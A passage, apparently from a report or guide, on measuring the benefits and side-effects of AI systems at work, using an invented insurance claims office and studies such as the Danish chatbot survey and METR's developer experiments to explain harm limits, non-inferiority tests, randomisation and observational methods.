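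*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a different survey, in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. Some had to verify claims the sender had not checked. One objected to documents with a note asking the reader to verify the AI-generated content, which felt like being handed the sender's job. These accounts describe how work moves to recipients but don't measure how much.

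An employer could improve on either survey by drawing a random sample of documents that pass between teams, before and after the launch, and asking each recipient how long it took to understand and correct the document. The questions should not mention AI. This method would allow a comparison with ordinary bad work and would also pick up documents that saved the recipient time.

### New tasks in Denmark

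Some of the work that AI moves is new work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 Danish occupations that chatbots were especially likely to affect, including office clerks, teachers and software developers. They invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete answers from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

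Even where employers did not promote chatbots, 12% of users said chatbots had given them new workloads. About 8% had entirely new tasks, and about 5% had more of their existing tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, around 18% of users had new tasks. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

About 4% of people who had never used a chatbot also reported new workloads from chatbots. Among teachers who had not used them, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to their pupils' use of AI. An employer that surveys only a system's users would miss these people.

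Some workers may have preferred new tasks such as writing prompts to whatever they did before, and the survey did not put a price on the extra work. Humlum and Vestergaard used official records to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out average effects on pay or recorded hours larger than 2%. A faster pace or unrecorded evening work might not appear in payroll records, though. Workers also judged for themselves which new tasks chatbots had caused, and their reports describe the chatbots of 2024, before AI agents were common in offices.

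### Backlogs in science

In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues published a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain (*AI in Science*). Those who reported a net time saving from AI saved, by their own account, an average of nearly seven hours a week. As THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out, this average leaves out anyone who broke even or lost time.

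The scientists mostly put the time back into research, and the next stage did not always keep up. They can now produce ideas faster, but their laboratories have the same benches and technicians. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

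Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than 1 hour 45 minutes. If respondents had not already subtracted this time from their weekly figure, the figure overstates how much time they saved. An employer running its own survey should therefore ask separately about time saved and time spent checking.

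Like other self-reports, the survey may be inaccurate, because scientists had to estimate both how long their work took and how long it would have taken without AI, and people can believe they are working faster when they aren't. Hall notes that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the research team works for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI systems. The survey also had no comparison group, so a backlog may have grown because of funding or staffing rather than AI.

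A longer backlog is not necessarily a harm either. It gives the laboratory more to choose from if most of the waiting hypotheses are good, but somebody has to spend time sorting them if most are poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the hypotheses' quality. A laboratory could check by recording how many ideas join the queue, how long they wait, and what share turn out to be worth testing.

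Averages can also hide who benefits. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of US workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and that these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The figures come from a survey of 38,375 adults and are again self-reported. For a claims office, they are a reason to look at each group of staff as well as the mean. An average saving of 4.5 minutes per claim could come from every handler or from a few who stopped checking. The office can use its own timestamps to find out which, and it can count calls and reopened claims and measure queue lengths without relying on staff estimates.

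### Set the baseline and the harm limit

To tell whether reopenings have risen, an insurer needs to know how much they normally vary. In the invented office, one team decides 700 claims in a five-day week, and an average of 28 (4%) are reopened. By chance alone, that team's weekly rate would usually fall between 2.5% and 5.5%. The whole office decides 16,800 claims a week, so its rate would usually stay between about 3.7% and 4.3%. A rate of 5.5% in one week would therefore be alarming across the office, though it means little for a single team. Seasons and changes in the mix of claims add further variation, so the baseline should cover more than a few quiet weeks.

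The office should group reopened claims by the date of the original decision. If it groups them by the date they were reopened, most reopenings in the first weeks after launch will involve claims that handlers decided without the assistant, and the assistant will look safer than it is. The office also has to keep the same definition of "reopened" throughout, or a manager could improve the figure by logging returned claims as new ones.

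The baseline may already include some AI use. In the Danish workplaces where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, about 41% of workers had used one at work. If the claims handlers have too, the evaluation compares the insurer's assistant with a mix of unaided work and private chatbot use. Asking them before launch, with a promise not to punish anyone, would at least show how common this is.

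A *harm limit* is the worst value of a balancing measure that the organisation will tolerate. The organisation should set this limit before launch, because a manager who has already announced a 15% gain will be tempted to tolerate more harm than they would have accepted beforehand.

The insurer should set the limit below the break-even point. If 9% of claims come back, it gains nothing and sends another 168 customers a day through the process twice. A 5% limit, for example, would allow about 34 extra reopened claims a day and preserve 3.6 of the 4.5 minutes saved. The choice of limit is a judgement about how much inconvenience to customers the insurer will accept in return for speed, so the complaints team and someone who represents customers should help to make it. For rare and severe harms, such as sending one customer's medical records to another, a single case, rather than a percentage,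 should be enough to start an investigation.

### Show that the harm stays within the limit

A small study can easily fail to detect a serious harm. If an evaluator compares reopening rates with and without the assistant after the launch and finds no statistically significant difference, they can't conclude from this that the assistant is harmless.

*Non-inferiority* testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers developed it to show that a new treatment that is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one is not much worse. They agree a margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept, and then calculate a confidence interval, a range of differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The new treatment passes only if even the worst difference in the interval is within the margin. For the invented insurer, a limit of 5% and a baseline of 4% give a margin of one percentage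 point.

Suppose the insurer tries the assistant in one team for ten working days and compares it with another team. Each team decides 1,400 claims. After 60 days, 56 claims (4.0%) have come back in the team without the assistant and 63 (4.5%) in the team with it. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to +2.0, and is not significant by a conventional test. But the assistant has not passed, because the interval includes a rise of two points, which is twice the margin.

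Now suppose 12 teams use the assistant and 12 do not, again for ten days, with the same percentages. Each group decides 16,800 claims, and the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.93 points. This time the rise is statistically significant, so the assistant probably does cause more reopenings. It still passes, because the whole interval is below the one-point increase that the insurer decided in advance to accept.

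Both calculations treat the claims as independent. Handlers in the same team share habits and managers, so the real intervals would be wider, especially with only one team on each side.

A carelessly run evaluation makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If half the handlers in the assistant group never open the drafts, a 1.6-point rise in reopenings among claims decided with the assistant will appear as a rise of only 0.8 points across the group. Evaluators therefore need to know who used the system. Repeated tests can also allow quality to decline. If the insurer compares each new version of the assistant with the previous one and allows another one-point rise each time, reopenings could go from 4% to 9% over five updates, with every version passing. Comparing each version with the original baseline prevents this.

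Measuring rare harms requires large samples. If a second handler rechecks 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds none that were wrong, the true rate of wrongful refusal could still be about 1%.

### Name a few primary harms

The more measures an evaluator tests, the more false alarms there will be, meaning apparent effects where the system had none. If the system affects none of 20 independent measures, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Measures in a real office often move together, which lowers that chance, but splitting the results by team raises it again. Testing five measures in each of 24 teams makes 120 comparisons, which would produce about six false alarms per round on average.

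One remedy is to require stronger evidence on each measure. Testing all 20 at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but it also makes real harms harder to detect. Suppose three of the invented teams use the assistant for ten days, three do not, and the assistant raises reopenings from 4% to 5%. A test at the 5% level would detect the rise about 60% of the time, compared with only about 21% at the 0.25% level.

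Naming two or three *primary harms* before launch and formally testing only those works better. The insurer might choose the reopening rate, wrongful refusals in the rechecked sample, and extra hours in the complaints and phone teams. With three harms, it could use a significance level of 1.67% for each and would detect the same rise about 43% of the time. The other measures are still useful, but an alarm from one of them should lead to a closer look or a fresh test rather than a conclusion. Naming the primary harms in advance also stops a manager from searching through 20 results afterwards for the ones that look good.

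If the assistant must pass non-inferiority tests on all three primary harms, each extra test makes a safe system more likely to fail without making a harmful one more likely to pass. If a safe system has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. The remedy is to collect more data rather than loosen the limits.

### Usage counts and combined scores

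Managers like to count logins and prompts because the software does it for them. These process measures show whether people use a system, which evaluators need to know, but they don't distinguish a handler who studies each draft from one who approves it unread. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% did so daily. Users there reported larger benefits than users elsewhere, yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect on their earnings. Usage targets can also do harm. Niederhoffer and colleagues argue that broadly ordering overloaded staff to use AI, without clear instructions, encourages them to produce workslop to show that they have complied.

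A single combined score also hides the harm, because the total depends on the weight given to each measure. Suppose handling time in the invented office improves by 15%, customer satisfaction improves by 5%, and reopenings get worse by 50%, from 4% to 6%. With weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, in that order, the overall score is +6.5. With weights of 50%, 20% and 30%, it is −6.5. The office's results are the same in both cases, and only someone's opinion of what matters has changed. A reader who sees only the total can't tell this.

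The net-time sum also combines a gain and a harm, but both are in minutes, and anyone can check the 90 minutes of rework against the records. The sum becomes misleading if the insurer tries to include harm to customers by counting each wrongful refusal as a number of minutes, because a fast enough assistant could then offset any number of refusals. Wrongful refusals need their own line in the results and their own limit.

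## Compare with work done without the AI system

The insurer's limits apply to harm that the assistant causes, so the insurer must estimate how many claims would have come back without the assistant. The reliability of that estimate depends mostly on what determines which staff get the assistant, and random assignment is safest.

### Randomise workers, teams or start dates

Suppose the invented insurer gives the assistant to handlers chosen at random. The handlers with and without it should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If the two groups' reopening rates later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause. The UK government tells evaluators to explore random assignment before other methods, partly because an AI system is software, so its owner can control exactly who has it and when.

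Randomising individual handlers works badly if they affect each other's work. Suppose the assistant raises its users' reopening rate from 4% to 6%. The users also ask teammates without the assistant to check doubtful drafts, which leaves the teammates short of time and raises their reopening rate from 4% to 5%. The comparison then shows a rise of one percentage point, half the true effect on users, and misses the harm to the teammates. Evaluators call this spillover or contamination. Avoiding it is the main reason for randomising whole groups, according to Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*.

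If managers want every team to have the assistant eventually, they can randomise the start dates. Six teams might start in each of four months, in an order drawn by lot. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. The evaluator should compare teams within the same month, or a seasonal change in claims will look like an effect of the assistant. This comparison lasts only three months, so it would miss slow harms such as handlers losing practice. The supplier may also update the assistant between one group's start and the next, which is one reason to record which model was in use, as the UK government advises.

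Even a well-run randomised comparison can miss a harm that both groups share. Suppose every team sends its reopened claims to the same complaints team, and the teams with the assistant send more than it can handle. All customers then wait longer, so the comparison shows no difference between the groups. To detect the harm, the insurer would have to compare the complaints team's queue with its baseline from before the assistant was introduced, or randomise whole offices instead of teams.

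A short trial can also mislead because the assistant is new. Handlers may check the first drafts carefully, then stop after a few hundred good ones, so the trial misses the harm. They may also be slow at first while they are learning, so the trial understates the benefit. Plotting the results by weeks since each team started helps show whether the effect has settled.

### Having the system and using it

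Some people who receive an AI system never open it. The evaluator should still count them in the group that has it, because handlers who choose to use the assistant may differ from those who ignore it, and dropping the non-users would undo the randomisation. This comparison estimates the effect of *access*. To estimate the effect of *use*, the evaluator divides the difference in results between the groups by the difference in their usage rates. In the earlier example, half the handlers never opened the drafts, so dividing the 0.8-point rise across the group by 0.5 gives the 1.6-point rise among users. The division assumes that access changes nothing for people who don't use the system.

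*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. The AI system made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but it did not improve the study's objective measure of quality, based on whether customers tried again. Quality also declined among some of the best-performing staff, which the average gain could hide. To find this decline, an employer would need to know how well each worker performed before using the AI system.

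The comparison group, like the baseline, may already include some AI use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave some workers access to the Copilot assistant. Workers in both groups could also use other tools, such as ChatGPT. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, reports the same for most of its participants. A harm common to all chatbots could therefore appear in both groups, and the comparison would miss it.

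### How many claims and how many teams

The insurer wants to be able to detect a rise in reopened claims from 4% to 6%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% *power*). If every claim is independent of the others, the number it needs in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

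The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. The office could collect enough for both groups in just over a day.

Claims decided by the same team are not independent. The usual remedy, explained in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015), is to calculate the sample size as if the evaluator were randomising individuals, then multiply it by a *design effect*. For teams of equal size, this is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per team and *ρ* is the within-team correlation. The correlation measures how much more alike two claims from the same team are than two claims from different teams.

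The correlations that matter here look tiny. At an average reopening rate of 4%, a correlation of 0.005 means that teams' underlying rates typically differ from the average by about 1.4 percentage points. A correlation of 0.01 means about 2 points. With 12 teams in each group, the insurer would need these numbers:

| Within-team correlation | Claims needed per team | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 1.1 |
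| 0.001 | 183 | 1.3 |
| 0.005 | 686 | 4.9 |
| 0.006 | about 2,200 | 16 |
| 0.01 | no number is enough | – |

The last row follows from the formula. The *effective sample* is the number of independent claims that would be as informative as the trial's claims. As each team decides more claims, the effective sample approaches the number of teams divided by the correlation. For 12 teams and a correlation of 0.01, that is 12 ÷ 0.01 = 1,200. The insurer needs 1,860, so its power could not exceed about 61%, however long the trial ran. Hemming and colleagues warn that a trial with a fixed number of groups may be infeasible for this reason, however many individuals each group contains.

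Clustering can also reverse a conclusion. The assistant passed the earlier ten-day trial, with 12 teams on each side, assuming that claims were independent. If claims within teams have a correlation of 0.005, the interval for the rise in reopenings widens to between −0.7 and +1.7 points. The assistant no longer passes because the upper end is well above the one-point margin.

Adding teams, perhaps from a second office, will help much more than adding claims from the same teams. Baseline data can help too. If some teams always have more reopened claims than others, comparing each team with its own past removes much of that difference. The insurer could also randomise individual handlers within each team. With 120 handlers on each side and a correlation of 0.01 between one handler's claims, it would need only about 18 claims from each handler. The drawback is spillover, so an evaluator has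 to decide whether teammates are likely to change each other's work enough to matter. For an assistant that one person uses alone, randomising handlers is often the better choice.

### METR's experiments with software developers

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has randomised tasks instead of people. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random whether they could use AI for each job. Because the developers had described the jobs before this choice, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into more pieces afterwards.

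The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, mostly through a code editor called Cursor, they took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and a slightly larger share with no visible activity.

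The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about AI in December 2026. The tools date from early 2025, and the setting favoured people working without AI, because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects were large, with strict standards. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if the effects of AI differ between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat elsewhere at the time could have found that work with AI took anywhere from 55% less time to almost three times as long. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is the more lasting finding. An employer that had only asked them would have recorded a 20% time saving when the work took 19% longer.

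METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

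These results suggest that AI had gone from a hindrance to a modest help. METR (2026) thinks developers probably were faster with AI by then, but calls its data an unreliable guide to how much faster. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Those who refused may well have been the developers AI helped most.

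Between 30% and 50% of the people who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. This had already happened to some extent in the first study. A participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

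Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, unaided work would look faster than it was. Time also became hard to measure because developers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the times did not always compare work of the same quality.

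METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time saved. That is plausible, but the size of the understatement is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, and the tasks they held back may well have had larger gains. TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much. TFD presents this as a rough exercise and deliberately chose values that favoured a large effect.

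A claims office could avoid some of these problems. Its claims arrive in a queue, so software can randomly select which ones come with a draft, and handlers need not choose which to enter in the trial. The office should also run the trial before most handlers have the assistant, because people who have never used it will not resent working without it. METR's difficulties suggest that an employer that waits until after launch to evaluate the assistant may find nobody willing to join the comparison group.

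Randomising claims can also miss some harms, though. Each handler would work both with and without drafts, so if the assistant made handlers less skilled or more tired, they would handle unaided claims worse too, and comparing the two kinds of claim would not reveal the harm.

### METR's later results

METR has since tried other methods, including an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. They typically thought that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) suspects that people use AI for extra jobs that would have taken a long time without it but matter little, such as making an attractive display of their data. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first experiment. A survey like this is cheap and can show what people use AI for, but it can't replace a comparison,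 given how wrong the 16 developers were.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and they had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

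Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the jobs that suited AI, and nobody had to work unaided. But the pilot could only compare one model with another, so it could not show how either compares with working without AI, or reveal any harm that both cause. An insurer could use the same design to test a new version of its assistant if it kept its pre-launch results as a fixed baseline.

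### Randomise encouragement

When everyone already has the AI system, an employer can still randomise who receives training or reminders to use it. This suits an office where managers refuse to withdraw the assistant but many handlers ignore it.

Suppose 35% of handlers in the invented office use the assistant. The insurer trains a randomly chosen half of them, and usage in that half rises to 60%. The trained handlers' reopening rate is 4.7%, compared with 4.4% among the others. Dividing the 0.3-percentage-point difference in reopenings by the 25-point difference in usage gives an estimated rise of 1.2 points among handlers who used the assistant because of the training.

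This works only if the training affects reopenings solely through use of the assistant. If the trainer also reminds handlers how to check evidence, their decisions may improve and hide harm caused by the assistant. The result also doesn't measure the assistant's effect on the 35% who would have used it anyway, and they may be the ones who rely on it most. Because training changes whether the assistant is used for only a quarter of the handlers, the effect on the whole group is a quarter as large, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many claims.

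### Difference-in-differences

Often an employer has already given the system to some teams without choosing them at random. An evaluator can then use *difference-in-differences*, which means measuring how much each group changed and subtracting one change from the other. Suppose the more careful teams volunteered for the assistant. Before the launch, 3.5% of their claims came back, compared with 4.5% in the other teams. Afterwards, the rate is 5% in both groups. It rose by 1.5 percentage points in the teams with the assistant and by 0.5 points in the others, so the assistant's estimated effect is an increase of 1 percentage point.

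The volunteers' rate rose by 1.5 points and the other teams' by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a rise of one point. A manager who looked only at the later figures would miss this effect, because they were the same for both groups.

The method assumes that, without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount, though they need not start at the same level. The evaluator can check whether their results moved together over the previous year or so, but that does not guarantee that they would have continued to. The assumption is likely to fail if managers give the assistant to teams that have just had a bad month. Those teams would probably have improved anyway, and their recovery could hide a real harm. Spillover can also distort the comparison. If the office starts sending difficult claims to the teams without the assistant, their results get worse and the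 assistant looks better than it is.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this method to study AI coding tools at 718 firms. Using records of about 300 million work events, they compared firms that adopted the tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code. The number of finished tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger tasks did not seem to explain this, because the study found no change in the predicted length of the average task.

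The extra code had piled up at the next stage, where colleagues review each other's work. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

Chen and Stratton argue that the time firms take to approve new software varies for reasons unrelated to how fast they are growing. Their argument is reasonable, but a firm that adopts agents early may also change its review rules or reorganise its teams at about the same time. Studying a large number of firms does not remove this doubt.

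A cut-off can provide another comparison group. If the office uses the assistant only for claims below a certain value, the evaluator can compare claims just below that value with claims just above it, since the two groups should be similar in other respects. This method, *regression discontinuity*, fails if handlers adjust a claim's value to put it on one side of the cut-off. It also provides little evidence about claims far from the cut-off, including the largest ones, where a mistake may cost the most.

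### Interrupted time series and before-and-after comparisons

If the whole office starts using the AI system on the same day, no comparison group is left. An evaluator with regular measurements from before the launch can extend the earlier trend and check whether later results depart from it, a method called an *interrupted time series*. Comparing only the averages before and after the launch ignores that trend.

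Comparing results with the average before launch can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them with the trend before launch. Suppose the invented office's reopening rate fell steadily over the year before launch, from 5.1% in the first month to 4.0% in the last, and then stayed at 4.0% for six months. The average before launch was 4.55%, so the rate after launch was about half a percentage point better than the average. But if the rate had kept falling by 0.1 points a month, it would have reached 3.4% by the sixth month after launch, so the actual rate that month was 0.6 points worse than the trend.

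The trend might have levelled off without the assistant, and the further an evaluator extends it, the less reliable it becomes. The method also assumes that nothing else changed at the time of the launch. It works best when there are many earlier measurements, the launch is sudden and the effect appears quickly. If handlers adopt the assistant gradually, the harm will also grow gradually and be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift in the measurements.

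METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a comparison of trends can depend on the analyst's choices. Over 11 weeks in 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

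METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. An insurer has an easier job because it can count reopened claims the same way every week.

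A simple before-and-after comparison is the weakest of these methods, but it is still worth making. The children's hospital that found more deaths after installing computerised order entry had only this kind of comparison, and the result was alarming enough to justify an investigation. Some side-effects barely need a comparison. If the assistant emails customers for documents that the office already has, the office can identify those requests from the assistant's log, without a control group.

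### Harms too rare to compare

The most serious harms may be too rare to appear in a trial, so seeing none does not mean that the risk is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the *rule of three*, for samples of more than about 30 cases: if a harm occurs in none of *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

If 3,000 claims show no instance of the harm, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 claims would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and at a higher rate the chance would be smaller. So a trial of 3,000 claims with no harm is compatible with a harm that affects more than three of the invented office's customers every working day, or about 840 in a year of 250 days. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 claims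 with no harm.

The rule applies only to cases that someone has examined properly, so a lack of complaints is not enough. If the checkers notice only half the wrongful refusals, finding none in 3,000 claims rules out only rates above about 1 in 500. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, so the upper limit it gives is too low if one fault in the assistant can affect a whole batch of similar claims.

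*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 claims came from customers with a disability, the rate for them could still be as high as 2%.

A comparison group helps little with harms this rare. To show that the assistant had doubled the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 claims, the insurer would have to check about 23,500 claims in each group, even if the claims were all independent. The insurer will usually learn more by investigating every case it finds, starting with what the assistant drafted and what the handler did with the draft.

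## Observe the work for effects nobody predicted

An evaluator who relies on a list of possible harms will measure only what somebody thought of before launch. Whoever wrote the list had to imagine how staff would use the AI system. Once staff have the system, they find shortcuts, pass jobs to each other and use it for things their employer never intended.

Ambient scribes, AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are a recent example from healthcare. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports that clinicians in England were enthusiastic about them overall, but that the scribes also had unintended effects. Clinicians changed how they communicated, their reports became more generic, and they began to write notes defensively.

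Inspecting finished work will not reveal much about these effects. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interview transcripts from a dataset compiled by the AI company Anthropic. They found that professionals freely obscured how much labour had gone into AI-assisted work, but were protective about whose views it expressed and whether they could stand behind it. Some workers go further and remove the signs of AI use. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 workers and found that people could regard hiding AI use well as proof of their expertise, and that hiding it gave their colleagues fewer chances to learn from them.

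### Watch people work, then ask about it

*Shadowing* means staying with someone while they do their job. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, two researchers spent up to four hours shadowing each clinician who could accommodate them. They noted how the clinician set up the scribe, where people looked and what the clinician typed afterwards. In a 30-minute interview that followed, the clinician was asked about particular moments, such as why they had edited a sentence in the draft. Without the interview, an observer could easily mistake a stylistic edit for the correction of an error.

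If managers choose whom to shadow, the observers will probably meet enthusiasts. For *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, researchers deliberately sought out sceptics as well, and stopped when they kept seeing and hearing the same things. They used the Rapid Assessment Process, in which a team combines site visits, interviews and short surveys to spend less time on site. According to *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place*, such a project can take as little as four or five days with two researchers, although more people and time make it more robust.

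Four hours of shadowing may not include an unusual case, so it helps to go through recent cases with workers too. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) visited 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management for about an hour and a half each. The workers demonstrated their AI system, then discussed its drawbacks and how they got around them. At the banks, an automated system approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. A bank that measured only how quickly it processed loans would have missed this burden. The evaluator should choose the cases, because workers may prefer to discuss the ones that went well.

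### Read the logs and collect the workarounds

Usage logs record when people opened a system and what they did with it. They are most useful for deciding where to look. Suppose the log in the invented claims office shows that one team approves most drafts within 20 seconds. The handlers may be skimming, or may have already read the drafts in another window. An evaluator would have to watch them work or ask them to find out. The log also omits anything handlers do with a private chatbot.

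A *workaround* is an unofficial way of coping with a system's limits. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a first-person account of one at a university. The project was meant to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund. But the fund's records would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. The narrator privately wrote a program to summarise the records, and Copilot could then use the summaries. An evaluator who asked only whether staff could now query the fund would have credited Copilot with the narrator's work.

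The narrator also says a manager publicly questioned the narrator's job title during a dispute over such projects. This is only the narrator's account, but it suggests why people keep workarounds quiet. An employer that simply bans workarounds may remove what makes its system usable.

### Eight months in a technology company

The best-known observational study of AI at work is by Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there. They studied a US technology company of about 200 people for eight months. Ye told Counts in an interview for the university's business school that the two researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would reduce or increase work.

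Ye was regularly on site, watching how people organised their days and which tools they used for which tasks. Ye also attended meetings, joined everyday conversations and held more than 40 interviews across the company's departments. Employees described each step of their work, what they now attempted that they would not have before, and how they felt at the end of the day.

AI did not free up employees' time. They took on work that would previously have gone to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted. They worked through former breaks, sending prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening. They also kept more tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Often nobody had asked them to do this.

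When people described prompting and experimenting, they said they felt momentum and could do more. When they considered their job as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. An evaluator who asks only whether AI helps with a task may therefore miss the strain.

Ye worries that the extra effort becomes the new standard and pushes people to take on still more. Over time, constant switching and too little recovery could impair their judgement and lead to more errors. That is plausible, but Ye gives Counts no error figures to support it.

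As a remedy, Ye and Ranganathan propose that companies develop an "AI practice", a set of deliberate habits for when and how people use AI. Before a major decision, a team might pause to hear one counterargument or to connect the choice to the organisation's goals. It might handle non-urgent AI output in batches and protect time for concentrated work, instead of reacting to each result as it arrives. It would also set aside time for people to talk to each other, so they don't spend the whole day alone with a tool. Ye reports no results from trying these suggestions.

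A study of one company can show that something happened and how it came about. This one is good evidence against assuming that time saved with AI will become free time. It can't show how much of the extra work AI caused, because it had no comparison group, and a new product or a demanding customer could also have made the year busier. It also relied on employees' memories of what their work was like before AI. A technology company that gives its staff broad access to AI may attract people who like to experiment, so the pattern may be less common at, say, an insurer.

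The Berkeley findings are compatible with the Danish payroll results, which could not include unrecorded work. An employer could test for the same pattern by comparing evening and lunchtime activity across all its work software between teams with and without the AI system.

### Configuration work

Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, argue that researchers have put too much effort into estimating the impact of language models and too little into watching people use them. Impact studies usually treat a job as a set of separate tasks and estimate how many AI could do or speed up. Alcaras and Ricci object that this leaves out unwritten knowledge, long-running routines and how tasks fit together. They prefer to study *consequences*, meaning how workers and a new technology gradually adjust to each other in daily practice.

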